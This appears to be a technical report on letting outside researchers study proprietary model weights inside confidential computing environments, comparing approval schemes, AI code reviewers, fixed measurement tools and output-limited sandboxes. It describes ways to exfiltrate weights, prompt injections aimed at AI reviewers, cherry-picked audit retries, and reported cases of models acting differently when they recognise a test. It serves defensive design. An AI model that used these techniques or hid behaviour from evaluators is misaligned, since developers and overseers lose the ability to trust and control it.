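For convenience, the guide allows shortened hashes, and its example uses only the first six hexadecimal digits. An attacker could write a malicious script, add a meaningless comment at the end, and keep changing the comment until the first six digits of the script's hash matched the approved ones. Six digits have 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations, and a laptop can try that many versions in about a minute. Matching all 64 digits is infeasible, so an owner of valuable weights should switch off or avoid shortened hashes.

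The settings file also needs limits, because nobody reads it before the script runs. If main.py executes text from params.json as code, a user can run any code through the template. Numeric settings can also leak weights. If a template returns the average of any block of weights the user selects, the user could select a block with one entry and get that exact weight. At one run every five seconds, a user could collect about 17,000 weights a day. That would hardly matter for a model with 744 billion parameters, but the same method is a serious risk if each run can return a megabyte. An owner should therefore restrict each setting to a stated range and cap the total output of all runs together.

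In *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens*, Kruger and Georg (2026) turn this kind of approval into a permit that an analyst can use later. Each permit ties one piece of open-source code to one pool of private data. When the analyst redeems the permit, a TEE runs the code and returns only the result, and a public blockchain records the event. Data owners can therefore control in advance how others process their data. The drawbacks for researchers are that the code must be open source, which reveals their method, and that an edited script needs a new permit.

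Templates work very well for parameter sweeps and fixed benchmarks, where most of the questions are known beforehand. They help much less when an unexpected result requires a new kind of measurement, which is when a researcher most wants a quick answer.

### Certifying what code does

If a script can't leak weights, its exact text doesn't matter to the owner. Ideally, the owner would approve that property once and accept any script that has it. This idea is older than confidential VMs. Imamura traces it to 2004, when Sadeghi and Stüble argued that a hash identifies a program but doesn't show its properties, which are what people relying on attestation want to know. In the same year, Haldar and colleagues proposed that a trusted virtual machine report high-level properties of the code it runs.

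Later researchers disagreed about who should certify a property. In a 2006 protocol by a group that included Sadeghi and Stüble, a trusted third party inspected a system and issued a certificate. Imamura objects that such a certificate proves only that the third party signed it, not that anyone inspected the system. A 2008 protocol replaced the third party with an agreed list of acceptable systems, but somebody still had to inspect each system to draw up the list. Proof-carrying code attaches a mathematical proof to the program. The recipient can check the proof without trusting anyone but needs a copy of the program, so this approach doesn't help an author who wants to keep the code private.

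Imamura's own proposal, from 2026, is to run the inspection inside a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues' Attestable Audits has a similar name to Imamura's system, but it tests models, not code. For a research script, Imamura's proposal would work roughly as follows.

1. The researcher sends the script to an audit program in a TEE. The audit program is public, so both sides can examine it and calculate its measurement.

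2. The audit program hashes the script, which gives h, and runs the checks listed in a public configuration C. These could include automatic code analysis, tests with random inputs, an AI review or a formal proof.

3. It combines h, C and the verdict V, puts their hash into the report data, and requests an attestation report. The report serves as the certificate.

4. The owner receives h, C, V and the certificate, but not the script.

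5. When the script later arrives at the launcher, the launcher hashes it and compares the result with h.

A compiled program also needs an attested build to link the source code's hash to the compiled file. A script doesn't need one, because the file that runs is the source code.

Imamura built the certificate-issuing half of this as a proof of concept. An SGX enclave takes in a Python script, checks its syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for known security problems in Python code. The enclave then issues a report containing a hash of the verdicts and a hash of the script. The prototype doesn't cover the later steps, in which a verifier connects the certificate to a running program.

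Bandit would do little to protect weights. It flags patterns such as a script that executes text as code, but the grey-image script contains no such pattern and would very likely pass. An owner needs to limit how much each result reveals about the weights, but that amount is hard to define, and ordinary security tools don't measure it. Banning all results that depend on the weights would forbid the research, because every useful result of an interpretability study depends on them.

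Imamura's warning about developers who show only their favourable audits also applies here. Suppose an AI check varies from run to run and passes a particular harmful script 10% of the time. A developer who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one pass, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, and can discard the other certificates. Prescribing the tests beforehand stops the developer from picking an easy one, but they can still retry a hard one. The launcher could solve this by auditing each script itself on arrival and logging every failure.

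It also matters who hosts the audit machine. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers tapped the connection to a server's DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. A researcher who hosted the audit machine could use this attack to forge a clean certificate, and a model owner who hosted it could try to read the script. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider. In the Gemini trial, though, the cloud provider was also the model owner, so an auditor in AVERI's position would need another host.

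Formal proofs would remove much of the doubt about verdicts, and they have become far more practical. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof. The proof verifies the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. A launcher is a much smaller program, and its rules ("no script can write more than one megabyte a day") are easy to state precisely. Proving once that the launcher enforces its rules looks like a better use of formal proof than proving something new about each of 20 scripts a day.

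### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can review changes at any hour, and if it runs inside a TEE, it can read code that the model owner never sees. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model in a TEE could score private code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. Attestation would then tie the score to the code's hash.

Rowstron built a system of this kind, described in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026). One party holds the private code, another asks questions about it, and a language model in a TEE reads the files and replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Here, the researcher would hold the code, and the owner might ask whether the script writes any weights to its results. Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private and checking five properties of each codebase, such as whether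 it implemented the system the paper described. He reports that it distinguished matching codebases from wrong ones.

The short replies limit what the owner can learn about the code. Each reply is one of four options and carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a script but enough to reveal an idea. For example, seven yes-or-no questions can identify which of 128 layers a script reads. The researcher should therefore have a say in which questions the owner may ask.

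Rowstron's system can review code with either a small open-weight model inside the TEE or a stronger model at an outside company, which then receives parts of the code. A researcher studying Gemini who chose Gemini as the reviewer would be sending that code to Google, which the TEE was supposed to keep from seeing it. Rowstron expects confidential GPUs to solve this by running strong models inside the TEE.

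Pereira and colleagues tested how reliably AI agents find bugs when reviewing code. They took 174 known bugs from 11 open-source Python projects, traced each one to the change that had introduced it, and had the agents review that change. They tried four models, each in two set-ups, and a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. The best agents found about a third of the bugs but did better on severe ones, where the two best agents found 46% and 49%. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so sensible comments are poor evidence that a reviewer has found the important problem. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to let AI agents assist human reviewers but not decide which changes to accept.

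These figures don't apply directly to protecting weights. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.2, is about a year old, and newer models probably find more bugs. An owner is also checking for something narrower than bugs in general, which should be easier. But the bugs in the study were accidental, and someone who wants to steal weights will try to hide the theft.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, but it lists many problems. A language model may approve a change it is unsure about, whereas a human reviewer will usually admit to being unsure. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, both may have the same blind spots, which matters when coding agents produce most of the edits. The paper recommends using several independent reviewers and requiring all of them to approve. If three reviewers each caught a third of the harmful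 scripts, and their failures were independent, together they would catch 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Shared blind spots would lower that figure.

An attacker can also put instructions to the reviewer in the script, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. *The End of Code Review* says that no defence fully solves this. Rowstron agrees that the reviewer can't avoid reading such instructions, because it has to read the files. His system keeps a signed record of everything the reviewer read, so the attempt can be proved later. That may deter a company that worries about its reputation, but it doesn't recover stolen weights. If the reviewer is an open-weight model, attackers can also test scripts on their own copy until one passes.

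Honest researchers will worry more about false alarms. In Rowstron's design, the party that owns the code receives an encrypted report with the reviewer's reasons, so a researcher could see why a script failed and correct it. Reviews may be slower than they seem, because Rowstron suggests, but didn't implement, a fixed reply time, such as 20 minutes, so that nobody can learn anything from the delay. With one question per edit, 20 edits would then take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is not much better than the meetings.

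For now, an AI reviewer is most useful for quickly rejecting bad scripts and showing a human which lines to read. Its approval alone should be enough only where the launcher already limits the damage a missed problem could do.

### Who should be able to refuse?

In the Gemini trial, each side could refuse any code. This is reasonable for a single evaluation, but in exploratory research it gives a company a veto over every step of a study of its own model. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the owner could refuse any research question. In one deployment, researchers who wanted to know whether the video platform Dailymotion's recommendation system favoured suggestive videos had to submit the question, an explanation and their code. Dailymotion agreed, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. A company that expected a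 more embarrassing answer might have refused. Beers and Toner suggest laws that require owners to accept important research.

A company can also limit what a study covers without reviewing any code. MINT Research reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training.

Agreeing on the research subject once, at the start, would help the owner and the researcher keep objections about it separate from objections about security. After that, the owner could reject a script only for a stated security reason, for example by naming the lines that could let the weights out. The researcher would then fix those lines or appeal to an independent reviewer, who could read the code without showing it to the owner.

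Somebody has to pay that reviewer. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies but does accept free use of their models.

The researcher also needs a veto, mainly over the inference code and the launcher, because both handle the secret prompts. If the owner updates the inference code during a study, the researcher should be able to review the change before sending more prompts. The party that hosts the machine can also switch it off at any time. In a study that lasts for weeks, this could erase unsaved results and force the other party to restart the session.

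## How much exploration is possible without approving every change?

Researchers can explore quite freely if the owner controls something that changes less often instead of approving every edit. The owner can accept only finished code that the researcher developed on another model. Alternatively, the owner can approve a measuring tool once and let the researcher choose its settings, which is enough for most probes and simple interventions. A looser option is to let any code run in a sandbox and restrict its output. This allows almost everything, but the protection depends entirely on isolation and small outputs.

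### A probe with an unexpected result

Suppose an outside researcher wants a probe that detects when a proprietary model is deceiving its user. The researcher writes 400 prompts, half telling the model to lie and half telling it to answer honestly. For each answer, the researcher takes the activation vector a at layer 20 and trains the probe to calculate

score = w · a + b

where w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive score means "deceptive".

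The probe gets 95% of the held-out answers right. On a new set of prompts, however, it flags a third of the honest answers, nearly all from prompts that read like exam questions. The probe may be detecting whether the model suspects a test rather than whether it is lying.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. It describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Models don't always say that they suspect a test. Anthropic used probes and other methods to analyse its model Mythos Preview, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%.

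The researcher now wants to run four experiments that weren't in the plan:

- rewrite the exam-like prompts as ordinary requests and score the answers again
- train a second probe that detects "someone is testing me"
- remove the second probe's direction from the activations and see whether the first probe still fires
- find which attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, carry the signal

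### Developing on a stand-in

Researchers using OpenSAFELY, the platform for NHS records mentioned earlier, write their code without seeing the protected data. They first define the dataset they need. According to OpenSAFELY's *Analysis workflow*, they also specify how they expect each variable to be distributed, and the software generates dummy records from this definition. They then write and debug the analysis on their own computers.

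According to the Bennett Institute (2025), which runs OpenSAFELY, the researcher then puts the code on GitHub and submits it, and the platform runs it automatically on the real records. The researcher can read log files and summary tables inside the secure environment. At least two trained people check that a result can't identify a patient before it leaves that environment, but debugging on dummy records needs no check.

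The Bennett Institute says that this approach discourages "mid-research iterations" that could bias the findings. The argument has some force for probes too, because someone who tries 60 layers and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy unless they test it on prompts they haven't used before. But when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, most of the work is iteration.

Mock models also share some of the limits of dummy data. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that dummy data is often cleaner than real data. It may contain no impossible dates and may not show which diseases tend to occur together. Similarly, a mock model with random weights won't have the few activation values, far larger than all the others, that real models often have and that can dominate a badly scaled probe. The researcher can make a mock more useful by planting a known "lie" direction in its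 activations and checking that the probe finds it.

An accurate mock can also reveal secrets, because its array sizes show how many layers the real model has and how long its activations are. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that companies can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. The researcher can avoid this by writing code that reads the sizes from the model it runs on and chooses a layer by relative depth, such as "one third of the way up". Trask and colleagues say that the two parties don't need to exchange a mock at all if they both use a standard interface.

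A similar open-weight model is a much better stand-in because it has learned something. The code, the prompts and the statistical method usually carry over to the protected model. Several kinds of findings don't:

- A probe's direction refers to the internal axes of one model. Another model may have longer activations, and even if the lengths match, the hundredth number means something different in each.

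- Some behaviour may appear only in very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of the vllm-lens add-on, cites work by Read and colleagues, who found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. They didn't find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

- Findings about single components depend on the architecture. *The Expert Strikes Back* compares twelve models and reports that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when few experts are active at once. A unit with a clear meaning in such a model may have no counterpart in a dense one.

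In the deception study, the researcher can build the whole first experiment on GLM-5.1 without approval, but must then wait for the owner to approve the finished script. The approved run shows the strange false alarms, which GLM-5.1 didn't produce. The researcher can still write the four follow-up experiments on GLM-5.1 but can't test there whether they explain the false alarms, so each one needs another submission and another wait.

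That is a serious problem in a short evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. At one approval a day, the researcher could run the first experiment and perhaps three of the follow-ups.

Planning for surprises reduces the number of approval rounds. The first script could train probes at every layer and include a rule such as "if more than 10% of honest answers trigger the probe, save the activations and train a second probe on prompt style". The owner would approve all the branches together. This works only for surprises the researcher can anticipate.

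### A fixed tool with free settings

The owner can also put a measuring tool into the base image, approve it once, and let researchers change its inputs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks. The later *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which presents Pour Demain's design, proposes a standard interface for this purpose. The interface gives researchers signals to analyze but not the weights, and a separate, controlled output channel limits how much they could extract.

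The design has four functions. The table shows how the deception study could use them.

| Function | What the researcher supplies | What it returns | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Prompts and layers | Activations | Training both probes |
| Steering | A vector, a layer and a strength | The model's altered behaviour | Pushing the model towards or away from "this is a test" |
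| Expert routing | Prompts | Which experts handled each token | Checking whether exam-like prompts use different experts |
| Input gradients | A prompt and a score | How strongly each part of the prompt affects the score | Finding the words that cause false alarms |

If x is the vector that represents one word and s is the probe's score, the input gradient ∂s/∂x measures how s responds to a small change in x. A large gradient on the word "exam" would support the researcher's suspicion.

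The add-on vllm-lens already works in roughly this way. According to Cooney's *vLLM-lens* documentation, each request lists the layers to record or supplies a steering vector with its layers, scale and word positions. Switching from layer 20 to layer 12 changes one number in the request, so the code and its measurement stay the same. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes a similar plug-in that reads a configuration file. The plug-in can also work with attention patterns, for instance to detect prompts meant to manipulate the model.

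The researcher can test every request on an open-weight model first, since both tools are open source. The study then runs much longer on the protected model without stopping for approval. The researcher can record all layers, train the first probe, score the rewritten prompts and train the second probe.

The owner still has to check what the tool accepts. The tool should take steering vectors as plain numbers and reject file formats that can run code when loaded. A vllm-lens request can also include the name of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. The owner may want to disable that option or accept only adapters produced by the study's own fine-tuning.

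Some developers have internal steering vectors that make a model less aware of being tested, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access. This arrangement suits that request particularly well, because the owner could store such a vector in the tool under a name and evaluators could apply it without seeing its numbers.

### The demonstration on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain's study of GLM-5.1 on eight H200s tested part of this design with vllm-lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the protected environment, report that confidential mode increased running time by 33 to 38%. They also ran the model without vllm-lens to find the cause of the slowdown.

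| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| vLLM without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vllm-lens, which needs CUDA graphs off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The times seem to come from another model, because the breakdown gives separate percentages for GLM-5.1. If so, 33% is the better estimate for GLM-5.1.

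Most of the slowdown comes from switching off CUDA graphs. To generate one token, the main processor sends the GPU hundreds of small operations. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once, and the processor can then replay it with a single instruction. But the hooks in vllm-lens are Python code that runs between layers, and a replay skips them. vllm-lens therefore turns CUDA graphs off, and every operation has to cross the encrypted link separately. Turning CUDA graphs off without any hooks produced a 33.1% slowdown, so the hooks themselves add only a few percentage points.

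In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured how much time each crossing adds. On a B300, starting one GPU operation took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode. At 500 operations per token, this would add about 9 milliseconds per token. The slowdown was smaller on the older H200, where confidential mode roughly doubled the time per operation. A team that moves this kind of work to newer GPUs may therefore see a larger percentage slowdown.

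The percentages leave out a larger slowdown from switching off CUDA graphs, which raised the time from 0.445 to about 1.57 seconds even without confidential mode. A researcher who uses vllm-lens in confidential mode waits nearly five times as long as an ordinary user of the same model (2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9). OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), an invitation to a Brussels event where OpenMined and Pour Demain proposed a European pilot, gives a figure of "5–7% extra inference time" for the 744-billion-parameter model. That figure matches the result for plain inference with CUDA graphs, and someone recording activations should not expect overhead that low.

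Running many prompts together should reduce the penalty. Confidential mode slows small units of work the most, according to NVIDIA, and a large batch gives the GPU more to do per instruction. Without confidential mode, vllm-lens's developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Recording activations from one layer made this only about 20% slower than plain vLLM.

Better software could also help. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off CUDA graphs only for the layers that have hooks. *DMI*, a tool for observing models in use, goes further by using hooks that record internal states inside CUDA graphs. It streams the data from the GPU to the main processor, so someone still needs to measure how well that works over an encrypted link.

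The speed is already good enough for the deception study. The vllm-lens developers tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with GLM-5 in 5 minutes 43 seconds, using twenty H100s without confidential mode. Adding 33 to 38% for confidential mode would bring that to just under eight minutes. Getting one script approved took 28 minutes in the 2024 trial, so avoiding an approval would save a researcher more time than a faster GPU would.

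### What a fixed tool leaves out

The published version of vllm-lens works only with the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. It supports activation capture and steering, but not Pour Demain's other two functions. Of these, input gradients would be especially hard to add because they need a backward pass, and vLLM is built to run models forwards. According to Pour Demain's paper, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but the measuring layer still needs to be implemented and tested.

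Even some simple interventions don't fit, such as the follow-up experiment that removes a direction d from the activations. As in the earlier hook example, removing d = (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), which means subtracting 3d. If a second word has the activation (5, 1), the hook has to subtract 5d. Steering adds the same vector everywhere, so adding −3d leaves the second word at (2, 1), which still contains 2d.

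For a fixed prompt, the researcher can work around this by recording the activations and then sending a different steering vector for each position. For text that the model is still generating, the workaround would need a new request for every token. It would be much easier if the owner included "remove a direction" as a function from the start.

The search for attention heads is where the study has to stop. vllm-lens has no function for changing a single head, and its documentation says that users must edit the source to add their own hooks. Coding agents can write such a hook quickly, but the new version needs the owner's approval and, if the tool is in the base image, a restart. A fixed tool also can't express:

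- an intervention that depends on a condition, such as "steer only when the deception score is above 2"
- a new method for tracing causes through the model
- a change to the training procedure
- a custom GPU kernel

Apollo Research's example with o3 would also need an extra function, since the experimenters edited the model's reasoning partway through an answer. The owner could probably add that function safely, because its input is ordinary text.

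Outputs still need limits when the tool is fixed. A researcher could use steering to feed a layer one chosen vector after another and record what the next layer receives. If the layer were purely linear, this would copy its matrix column by column, as hidden code could in the earlier example. Real layers are more complicated, but with enough examples the researcher could train a close copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that even smaller outputs, such as log-probabilities (the model's scores for possible next words), can disclose details such as the length of the model's activations.

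### Any code, but a narrow exit

In a sandbox, the researcher can change the code freely. The base image contains the isolation software and an exit program that controls everything leaving the machine. The hardware measures both at launch. The launcher described earlier can still record the hash of each script, but the owner no longer relies on that record to protect the weights.

The owner's guarantee becomes "whatever code runs, no more than this amount of data gets out". This holds only if the research code has no network connection and cannot change the exit program or its limits. As with the launcher, the code must have no access to the attestation device or the decryption key.

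Code in the sandbox can read all the weights by design, so a failure of the isolation could expose all of them. With a fixed tool, a researcher has to find a flaw in approved code before reading any weights directly. A sandbox therefore justifies a much more careful review, though of much less software. A good design would put the exit program in a separate VM, so that research code that broke out of its container would still face another barrier.

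Attestation won't stop an escape while it is happening, because the launch measurement stays the same until the VM restarts. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its sandbox or weights, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. For that to happen, something inside the machine would have to keep checking for changes and stop the session when it found one.

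### How much can an output carry?

Suppose the exit program lets out exactly B bits. There are 2^B possible outputs, so the researcher can distinguish at most 2^B cases. Three bits give eight possible outputs, enough to reveal whether each of three chosen weights is positive or negative. If the weights contain W bits of information, the output can carry at most a fraction B/W of that information. Both limits hold whatever code the researcher runs.

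At one megabyte a day, a study lasting 20 working days could release 20 MB. That is about 0.003% of a 744 GB model, or 20 million of its 744 billion one-byte parameters. An attacker who could losslessly compress the weights to half their size could get twice that share. The bound is pessimistic because honest results contain very little information about individual weights, but it holds even if the researcher is dishonest.

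The next table applies the same counting to outputs from the deception study, for a model whose activations have 6,000 numbers of two bytes each.

| Output | Most information it can carry | Time at 1 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy figure with one decimal place | About 10 bits | Under a second |
| Right or wrong for each of 400 answers | 400 bits | About 4 seconds |
| One probe direction | 96,000 bits (12 kB) | 17 minutes |
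| Uncompressed grey image, 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 8 million bits (1 MB) | 1 day |
| Activations at one layer for 400 answers of 100 tokens | 3.84 billion bits (480 MB) | 480 days |

Researchers should therefore train probes inside the machine and export only the accuracy, or at most the probe's direction. Exporting raw activations to train the probe elsewhere would use more than a year's allowance. For the same reason, a fixed tool should include a function that trains a simple probe.

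The limit protects well against theft of the whole model but poorly against theft of small secrets. The number of layers takes only a few bits, and a hidden system prompt or a small LoRA adapter could fit into 20 MB. The limit also has to cover the combined output of everyone who studies the same model, because ten teams with 1 MB a day each could secretly work together and extract 10 MB a day.

The exit program has to count not only files but also the signals a job can send by failing or by finishing at a particular time. If a job can succeed or fail at any of 16 times that the researcher can tell apart, it has 32 possible outcomes, which carry log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Fifty jobs a day would leak 250 bits, so a 256-bit decryption key could leave in just over a day without appearing in any result. This is another reason to erase the key before research code starts. Releasing results only at fixed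 times would close most of the timing channel.

Anything that appears on a remote researcher's screen has left the machine too. OpenSAFELY lets researchers look at summary results before anyone has checked them for release. A model owner can't safely copy this by allowing unlimited viewing, because a remote researcher could record the screen and decode the images later. The owner would have to count everything displayed towards the allowance or make researchers work in a supervised room.

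People or software can check outputs as well. OpenSAFELY's two reviewers look for data about individual patients, which a trained person can often spot, but weights hidden in the last digits of a results table would look like rounding. *Auditor in a box* discusses replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model in a protected machine. Such a model could respond faster and catch obvious attempts, but it would have the same difficulty detecting hidden data. A size limit restricts how much can leak even when the checker notices nothing, so it should come first.

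### The deception study inside a sandbox

The researcher can now run all four follow-up experiments without stopping for approval. One script rewrites the prompts and trains the second probe. Another removes the direction while the model generates text. When the false alarms disappear, the researcher writes a new hook that switches off one attention head at a time. A model with 60 layers of 64 heads yields 3,840 effects. At two bytes each, the full table is under 8 kB, so the researcher can export it the same day.

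Instead, the delays come when results leave the environment. If the head results look odd, the researcher may want to inspect raw activations, but these are far too large to export, so they have to choose a summary, write code to compute it, and look at that. Debugging also uses some of the export allowance. Fifty error reports of 5 kB each would take up a quarter of a megabyte. Anthropic and Pattern Labs write in their paper on confidential inference that TEEs disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so the researcher can't pause the machine from outside to see what went wrong.

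A coding agent running inside the sandbox could read full error reports and large arrays of activations, try dozens of hooks, and send out a short report. An agent on another company's servers would lose this advantage, because everything it read would have to pass through the exit. An agent inside the sandbox needs its own GPU memory, and the researcher would have to check its conclusions from small summaries. Even so, this could be the best way to combine fast exploration with a very small allowance.

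### Choosing an arrangement for each task

A new scorer often doesn't need to run in the protected environment. If a fixed tool returns the model's answers, the scorer can run on the researcher's own computer, where editing it affects nobody else. Four hundred answers of 2,000 characters each total about 800 kB, which would fit within a limit of one megabyte a day. Only scorers that read activations have to run in the protected environment.

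Fine-tuning is more demanding, although Apollo Research counts it among the minimum access that evaluators need. If the researcher only wants to supply new training examples, the owner can approve one training program without reviewing the examples. The tuned model has to stay inside the confidential environment, and later results should carry its hash instead of the original model's. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced training throughput by 30 to 32% for LoRA, which trains only an adapter, and by 18 to 21% when training all the weights. LoRA slows down more because it does less computation at each step but still needs much of the same coordination between processor and GPU. These losses are higher than the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid found on B200s, so a team should test its own set-up before planning a long run.

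The table lists the arrangement that restricts the researcher least without giving research code more access to the weights than the task needs.

| Task | Least restrictive workable arrangement | When the researcher has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Finished code, developed on a mock or open-weight model | Once, for approval |
| New scorer | Fixed tool that returns answers, with the scorer on the researcher's own computer | Not for changes to the scorer |
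| Probe | Fixed tool that records activations and trains the probe inside | When the tool can't record the required part of the model |
| Causal intervention | Fixed tool for steering; sandbox for single heads, conditions or new methods | For a new tool function, or for large outputs from the sandbox |
| Custom kernel | Sandbox, with the exit program in a separate VM | When the kernel needs a new driver, which means a new base image |
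| Fine-tuning | Fixed training program if only the examples change; sandbox if the training code changes | For approval of a new training program, or for large outputs from the sandbox |
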